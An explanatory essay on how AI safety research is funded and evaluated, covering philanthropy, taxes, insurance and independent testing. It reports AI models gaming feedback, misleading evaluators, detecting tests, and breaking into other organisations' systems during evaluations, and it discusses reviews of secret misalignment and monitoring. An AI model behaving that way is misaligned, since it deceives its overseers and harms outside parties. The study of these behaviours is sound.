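A government institute can show its findings to people with the power to act on them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He says the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model also reached other governments.

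The biggest weakness of governments is that voters rarely reward prevention. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh gives the example of the many rich countries that began 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity, despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. He adds that voters gain almost nothing from studying such risks, since each has so little influence over them. AI is a harder case than pandemics because there has been no AI catastrophe to remind people of the risk.

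A change of government can also undo the work. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a few months later his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute, dropping "safety". Britain's institute fared better. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

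Another difficulty is that governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI talent, as Faivre and Cen (2026) observe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. But Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by working more like a start-up than a ministry. Irving found that the bureaucracy became easier to deal with as the institute produced results.

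Capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it watches, is harder to rule out. The institute advertises its priority access to the best models. If that access depends on developers' goodwill, an institute that publishes a damaging result risks losing access to the next model. Staff who came from developers may also want to go back. A legal right to test models would remove the first pressure but not the second.

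### Few donors, and fortunes made from AI

Philanthropy used to be too small to do what governments could, but that has changed quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about what Shulman and Thornley wanted the American government to spend on AI each year. It may pay out less each year than it commits, because many commitments cover several years. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, for example, covers three.

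Most of this money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Applying to other funds doesn't always reduce a group's dependence on him. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes one fund that relies on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a new one whose first backers include both Tallinn and Moskovitz. Older foundations are beginning to give, but on a smaller scale. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) plans to spend $100 million by 2031 on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together. That is about $20 million a year, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI alone in 2026.

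When FTX went bankrupt in 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some groups then had to give back money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, agreed in 2023 to repay about $27 million. A research group can protect itself by keeping reserves and finding several unrelated funders, though Resolution has only one funder so far.

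AI companies may provide much of the next wave of money. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't binding. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). It will divide that sum between disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", and counts part of it towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

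Nobody can tell from these totals how much will reach safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes alignment as "one part of the puzzle", alongside issues such as child safety and biological threats. That wider view fits the definition of a smooth transition that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, but it would let the foundation spend very little on alignment. The foundation's first grants had other purposes. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in December 2025, then another $9.5 million to groups that use AI in areas such as health.

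A donor with shares in a developer also has a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor owns $10 billion of a developer's shares and could fund research that might persuade legislators to limit the company's products, cutting its value by a fifth. If it did persuade them, the donor would lose $2 billion. Some donors would pay for the research anyway, but a funding system shouldn't depend on that. Investors can have this conflict as well as founders, and Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

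Donors could sell their shares early, which would also protect their grants from a fall in AI share prices. They could also give the money to people who choose projects independently, as OpenAI says it has done with the Alignment Project.

### A tax on AI chips

Unlike donors, governments can make others pay. Jones told Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could fund safety research. Lashkari's estimate implies that American investment in AI is roughly $310 billion a year. If half of that went on chips, a share chosen only for illustration, a tax of about 0.65% would raise $1 billion a year.

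A tax that low would hardly slow anyone down. A government that also wanted to make developers pay for the danger they create would need a much higher rate, which would also hit harmless uses, because a chip used to model proteins costs the same as one used to train a dangerous system. The government could exempt safety research, but developers would then have a reason to relabel their other work. Gan notes that such relabelling is harder to detect than whether a customer is training a model or running one.

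The tax may not fall on the activity that causes the danger, either. A developer could pass the tax on to customers through higher prices, or buy fewer chips and cut the work it valued least, which in a race is unlikely to be capability research.

A tax has practical advantages over most new regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that tax agencies already know how to collect and audit, and that they can tax something measurable without defining safe AI. Congress can also pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's legislators have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use.

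But a later majority could repeal the tax just as easily, and companies might move their computing to places without one. Safety research would also have to compete for the revenue. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI fund, for instance, would support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. A chip tax is therefore a good way to raise money for safety research only if the law that creates it also earmarks revenue for that research.

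### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives developers a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing harm themselves, without the government having to choose projects. Its effect depends on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. A developer that ignores a danger may therefore look reasonable if no other developer studies it either. Strict liability avoids this problem by making the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. Neither rule creates a fund for research that all developers need.

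In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that compulsory insurance could create a private funder for safety research. Exploratory safety research has high upfront costs, and a company must pay them before knowing whether the research will work. The cost is the same however many developers use the results, which also spill over to competitors. Suppose a $50 million project would save each of five developers $20 million in accidents. None of them would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $100 million. An insurer that covered all five would save $100 million in claims, so it would fund the project.

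Trout does not think all safety research has this problem. Developers willingly refine methods they already use, such as training models on people's ratings. He is more worried about young fields, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to get useful work from a model that nobody trusts.

A badly designed mandate wouldn't help. If the law required many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of accidents, insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout proposes a narrower law:

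1. Only the few leading developers must buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes.
2. Each needs cover of about $2 billion or more, from a highly rated insurer that it doesn't own outright.
3. The government encourages the developers to set up a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own together and that returns any surplus to them.
4. If they refuse, the government forces insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

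The threat in step 4 matters because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide large amounts of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects them to refuse cover much above $500 million.

His main precedent is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and later tied it to a mutual insurer. The inspectors had real power, and in one case got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. But the operators already had liability insurance before the accident, so insurance alone hadn't prevented it. The industry reformed itself only after the accident and under the threat of stricter regulation.

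The insurer's losses are also capped at the policy's maximum payout, a problem Trout's argument doesn't fully resolve. In Ball's example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, a $2 billion policy would cover 0.04% of it. If a $10 million project cut the chance of that attack by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $5 billion to society but only $2 million to the insurer. Insurance can therefore stop developers from waiting for one another to pay, but an insurer deciding which research to fund would still leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

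Trout replies that developers' safety efforts probably stop rising once the possible damage is large enough, and that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction. The second claim is plausible for protecting models from thieves, but less convincing for a model with hidden aims that cause no insurable accidents until it is too late. He accepts that insurers won't fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products, and he still considers public grants essential. A mutual owned by the developers would also be unlikely to fund research into limiting their power.

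Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it didn't finance the paper. His conclusions don't all favour such companies, since he sees little reason to make insurance compulsory for ordinary product errors, which AI insurance start-ups already cover.

### Sharing the cost between countries

Countries, like companies, can wait for one another to pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a possible solution, in which a country gains so much from a public good that it pays even if nobody else does. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a *privileged group*.

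Whether a country belongs to one depends on its population and on how effective the research is. The table shows how much $1 billion of research would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying for a country's benefit to exceed the cost, counting only its own citizens' lives and valuing each at $10 million.

| Who pays the $1 billion | Population | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
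| Britain | 69 million | 1 in 690,000 |
| Canada | 41 million | 1 in 410,000 |
| Australia | 27 million | 1 in 270,000 |
| Britain, Canada and Australia together | 137 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by 1 in 400,000 for each $1 billion spent. If AI research lowered it at the same rate, Australia would lose by paying alone and Canada would only just gain, but both would clearly gain if they shared the cost with Britain. The United States would gain even if it paid for everything. This gives other countries a reason to leave the whole cost to the US, and gives the US a reason to ask them for contributions before it starts funding the research.

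Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries should not wait for a global agreement. Nuclear, aviation and food safety rules mostly began as national or regional responses to accidents and became international later. Starting at home also makes it clear who is responsible, whereas a global problem can easily end up with no one responsible for it. However, they warn that a great power acting alone may make its rivals race harder. Countries may also keep safety methods secret because the same methods make their AI more capable.

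The Alignment Project shares costs on a small scale, with Canadian and Australian public bodies joining a fund that Britain runs. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed something more ambitious: global funds for safety research, with money from states, companies and donors. Under either model, a country could use the results without contributing, but withholding safety findings from non-payers would make everyone less safe.

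A fund can withhold the inputs to research from countries that don't pay. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, money and skilled people are limited, even though the knowledge they produce isn't. A joint fund could publish all its findings but reserve its computing cluster, training places and seats on the selection board for countries that pay. Poorer countries that use AI but don't build it could have places without paying, since they have little control over the danger.

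### Matching the payer to the research

The ratings below are judgements, based largely on the cases above.

| Means of payment | Speed | Scale | Independence from developers | Expertise | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | Weeks | Over $1 billion a year | High, unless the donor owns AI shares | High, but in small teams | Very little |
| Government grants | Months or years | Potentially the largest | Fairly high | Depends on the reviewers | High |
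| Government institutes | Slow to build, then fast | Medium | Medium | High if they can keep staff | High |
| Tax on AI chips | Slow to pass, quick to collect | Billions a year | High | Needs someone else to choose projects | High |
| Liability | Years | Limited by what companies own | High | Low in most courts | Medium |
| Compulsory insurance | Years | Probably hundreds of millions a year | Low in a mutual | High if developers lend engineers | Low once the law has passed |
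| Funds shared with developers | Months | Tens of millions so far | Medium | High | Medium if a government chooses |

Exploratory theory suits donors best, because they can move quickly and accept that most projects will fail. Governments are better placed to run independent tests, since they can act on a bad result, but some testers should have other funders in case the government doesn't want to hear bad results. Research on limiting developers' power needs money from people who don't own shares in those developers. Liability and insurance work best for security and for accidents whose cause a court can trace, where developers mainly need a stronger reason to do work they already know how to do.

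Donors have the advantage of speed for now. A new tax or insurance law could take years, and advanced AI may arrive first. But relying on donors means that a couple of people at one foundation can decide which dangers get serious study, and nobody can vote them out. The fact that they are spending private money partly answers this objection, but their choices also affect where scarce researchers work.

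A donor can give up some of that power and save time by using someone else's selection of proposals. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and smaller donors may have no staff at all. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. Funding all of them at its average grant size would cost about £18 million.

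## Checking whether the money bought extra safety

A funder can see what its researchers produced but not what would have happened without the grant. *Additionality* is the part of the result that depended on the funder's money. It shrinks if a company would have done the work anyway, or if the company cuts its own spending because of the grant (economists call this *crowding out*). Safety research can also speed up capability research, which offsets some of the safety benefit.

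### A $10 million example

Suppose a donor gives a university group $10 million to study how to make models more honest. The numbers are invented, except the 30% in step 3, which comes from the range that Gan's model produced for faster racing.

1. Judged on its own, the research saves 20 American lives in expectation.
2. A developer had planned to do half of the work itself and drops its plans when it hears about the grant. The grant is therefore responsible for only 10 of the 20 lives.
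3. The new methods make it seem safer to move quickly, so developers speed up. This cancels 30% of the benefit and leaves 7 lives.
4. The developer spends the $5 million it saved on capability research, which costs 2 lives in expectation and leaves 5.

The cost per life saved rises from $0.5 million to $2 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the grant is still worth five times what it cost. A project that would save 5 lives on its own also looks worth five times its cost, but it ends up slightly harmful. Crowding out reduces the 5 lives to 2.5, faster progress reduces them to 1.75, and the developer's extra capability research then leads to 2 deaths, for a net loss of 0.25 lives.

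Step 2 can't make a good grant harmful, because the work the developer would have done anyway would also have sped up AI. Step 4 can make one harmful, so a funder should find out what a developer does with the money it saves. If the developer had moved its $5 million to equally good safety research, the crowding out would not have reduced the grant's benefit.

### What would have happened anyway

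In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell estimated additionality for another kind of grant, the research money that the US Department of Energy gives small companies. Officials had ranked the applicants, which gave her a good comparison between companies just above the cutoff and those just below it. Winning a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The second-stage grants of up to $1 million made little difference.

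The Alignment Project could try the same thing with the 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund. If, two years from now, most of those teams have done the work with other money, the grants probably changed less than the list of 60 funded projects suggests. The answer would be rough with so few proposals, and the comparison would be fair only for projects that the reviewers ranked close together.

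For work inside a developer, the best evidence is what the company already does at its own expense. Dario Amodei recently answered a critic by listing safety measures that he said had cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints the list in full. One measure was a set of filters against biological weapons, which block so many harmless questions that competitors advertise their laxer filters to biologists. A donor who had offered to pay for Anthropic's filters would have bought almost no extra safety. The list is Amodei's defence of his own company, though, and it covers product and policy decisions more than research.

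### Training models from human feedback

The most important test of whether safety research makes AI safer is a method that now helps to train nearly every chatbot. Around 2015, Open Philanthropy had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring the right goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described the method, which teaches goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Donors and a large company both paid for the work, because the researchers were at OpenAI, then a non-profit that depended on donations, and at DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company.

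The method works like this:

1. The system attempts a task, and a person watches two short clips of its attempts and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which clip people will prefer.
3. The system practises to raise its score from the reward model, while people keep comparing new clips.

A person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also noticed that a robot hand meant to grasp an object had learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

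OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used ratings from about 40 contractors to retrain versions of GPT-3, a model that was good at continuing a text but bad at doing what people asked. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the information in a given text, the retrained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original models. Retraining the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

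This was a bargain for a company. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used the chatbot in January 2023. Research that began as safety work had helped create a mass market for chatbots.

Critics say that this made the world less safe. ChatGPT's success drew billions of dollars into AI and pushed Google and others to release competing products sooner. The training may also hide faults instead of removing them, as it did with the robot hand. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers under time pressure. After training from human feedback, the model was no more accurate but was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on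 a programming task.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He saw human feedback as a first step towards methods in which AI helps people judge work they can't check alone, and thought researchers had to get the simple version working first. He also thought the research had sped up AI only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and it became more certain as models improved that companies would use human feedback anyway. The idea also predated 2017, as Knox and Stone at the University of Texas had used people's ratings to train a program to play Tetris in 2008.

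This argument is a good defence against the charge of doing harm, but it also reduces the credit the safety researchers deserve. If companies would have developed the method a year later, the researchers brought both ChatGPT and its better behaviour forward by a year. That year would still be valuable if it led to better ways of supervising advanced AI, but so far that is only a hope. The commercial effect is much better documented than any effect on the risk of catastrophe.

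A donor deciding today would have an easier choice, since developers now refine this kind of training for their own profit.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out three months later, so the grant is very unlikely to have caused it. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from funding research, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

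The grant page disclosed an unusual number of personal ties. Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people judging the grant were therefore close to the people who would benefit from it, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

The influence didn't last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner soon left the board. Thorstad cites the grant as an example of a donation that may have done as much harm as good.

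How much harm the grant did depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The $30 million was almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations OpenAI received as a non-profit, so it mattered at the time. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI would probably have attracted an investor of that size without the grant. Most likely, the grant sped OpenAI up slightly and bought a board seat that was ineffective when it was needed.

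Paying for influence is especially hard to evaluate because some of a board's successes stay private. A funder that tries it again should write down beforehand which decisions it hopes to change, then check each year whether those decisions have changed, while it can still stop paying.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Funders often judge technical research by whether models do better on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions. That can mislead them, because a more capable model may score higher even without safety research.

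Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, measured the problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, then calculated one capability score for each model. This score explained about three quarters of the differences between the models' test results. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

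Scores on some safety benchmarks tracked models' general capability very closely. The correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, for both ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was weak for several tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and recommended benchmarks that capability alone doesn't improve.

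A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer myths is better for its users, whatever the cause. But a high correlation means the next model would probably have improved without the grant. Suppose a model's honesty score rises from 60 to 75 during a project, and its higher capability alone would have taken it to 72. At most 3 of the 15 points are due to the project.

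Later work found further problems with the tests. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic described similar weaknesses in November 2026. Scores can change with the order of the answer options, and a model that refuses every question about suicide can look safe while failing someone in a crisis.

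Models may also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become far more capable since then, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

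A funder can partly check whether a method makes a model safer by asking researchers to apply it to one copy of the model and leave another copy unchanged. Any difference between the copies then comes from the method, but they may differ only in how well they behave during tests.

### Paying for independent testing

Unlike training from human feedback, testing by outsiders does little to make a model more useful, and its most valuable results are often ones the developer would prefer not to hear. A grant for it should therefore displace less company spending and speed up AI less.

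Two of the best-known testers get their money from outside the companies. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Donors fund METR. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. METR earmarked the grant for tests of whether AI systems can act on their own (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). It also lists several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters.

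METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its donation page. This seems stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, once described a policy that allowed donations from employees below senior level, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding.

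The same post contains some evidence that donations led to work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring, and that a lack of money limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay. Another donation would therefore probably have led to more testing, though some of the money would have gone on matching those salaries.

In one case, METR's involvement clearly changed what a company knew. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. While collecting transcripts to send to METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481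 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might eventually have found the fourth incident without METR's request.

The same episode shows that testing can do harm. All four incidents happened during evaluations that an outside partner had built. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, Anthropic had told the models the environment was a simulation, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. A funder who pays for dangerous tests should also pay for secure places to run them.

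### What METR found at Anthropic

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two parts of the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion both times, but it was less convinced by the evidence and thought Anthropic had understated how fast its research was speeding up.

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that a model might secretly work against its developer. Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected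 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November review was about AI speeding up AI research. In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had understated the acceleration. METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. METR separately estimated that the speed had roughly doubled by October, but that doesn't prove the August statement was wrong at the time, since the speed was still rising.

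Five days after the November review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR may not have caused the change. Anthropic had invited the assessment, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company might have made the announcement anyway. But METR's reviews have affected Anthropic's documents before. In March and May, METR expected Anthropic to update the public versions of two earlier reports that METR had reviewed.

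None of this shows that the risk fell. Anthropic's July models were as dangerous after the reviews as before them. The reviews changed what people knew, and some of that was bad news, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. As with asteroid surveys, the benefit comes when somebody acts on the warning. To conclude that the reviews made anyone safer, a funder would need to see Anthropic delay a release, strengthen its monitoring or move computing power to safety research, and have some reason to think the reviews prompted it. McCandlish promised new safety and security measures, which would count if the company could tie them to something METR found.

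Outsiders also have to take much of METR's work on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that McCandlish accepted this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. His concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful capability research, but it is also a convenient argument for a company with commercial secrets. Anthropic could show the full version to a government body, such as the AI Security Institute, for a second check without publishing it.

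Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. The published reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's methods while the company was preparing to sell shares. The point about METR's limited authority still stands, because it can't order a developer to do anything.

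Access has improved since the October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed that review. On 15 October, the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

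More money could pay for more examiners, and for the same examiners to compare several developers. METR tried such a comparison in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). No single developer has much reason to pay for a study that shows how it compares with its competitors.

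### Warning signs and measures

A funder should worry if:

- a developer starts selling products based on the research soon after the grant, which suggests that it would have paid for the work itself;
- a developer's own spending on the same kind of safety research falls after the grant;
- safety scores rise only as fast as capability would predict;
- the developer can stop an evaluator from publishing bad results.

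It can track:

- how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected did the work anyway, and how much later;
- the difference a method makes between two copies of the same model;
- how many developers still use the method a year later;
- how many serious problems outside testers found before the developer did;
- how often a finding changed a release, a safeguard or a training run, and how long that took.
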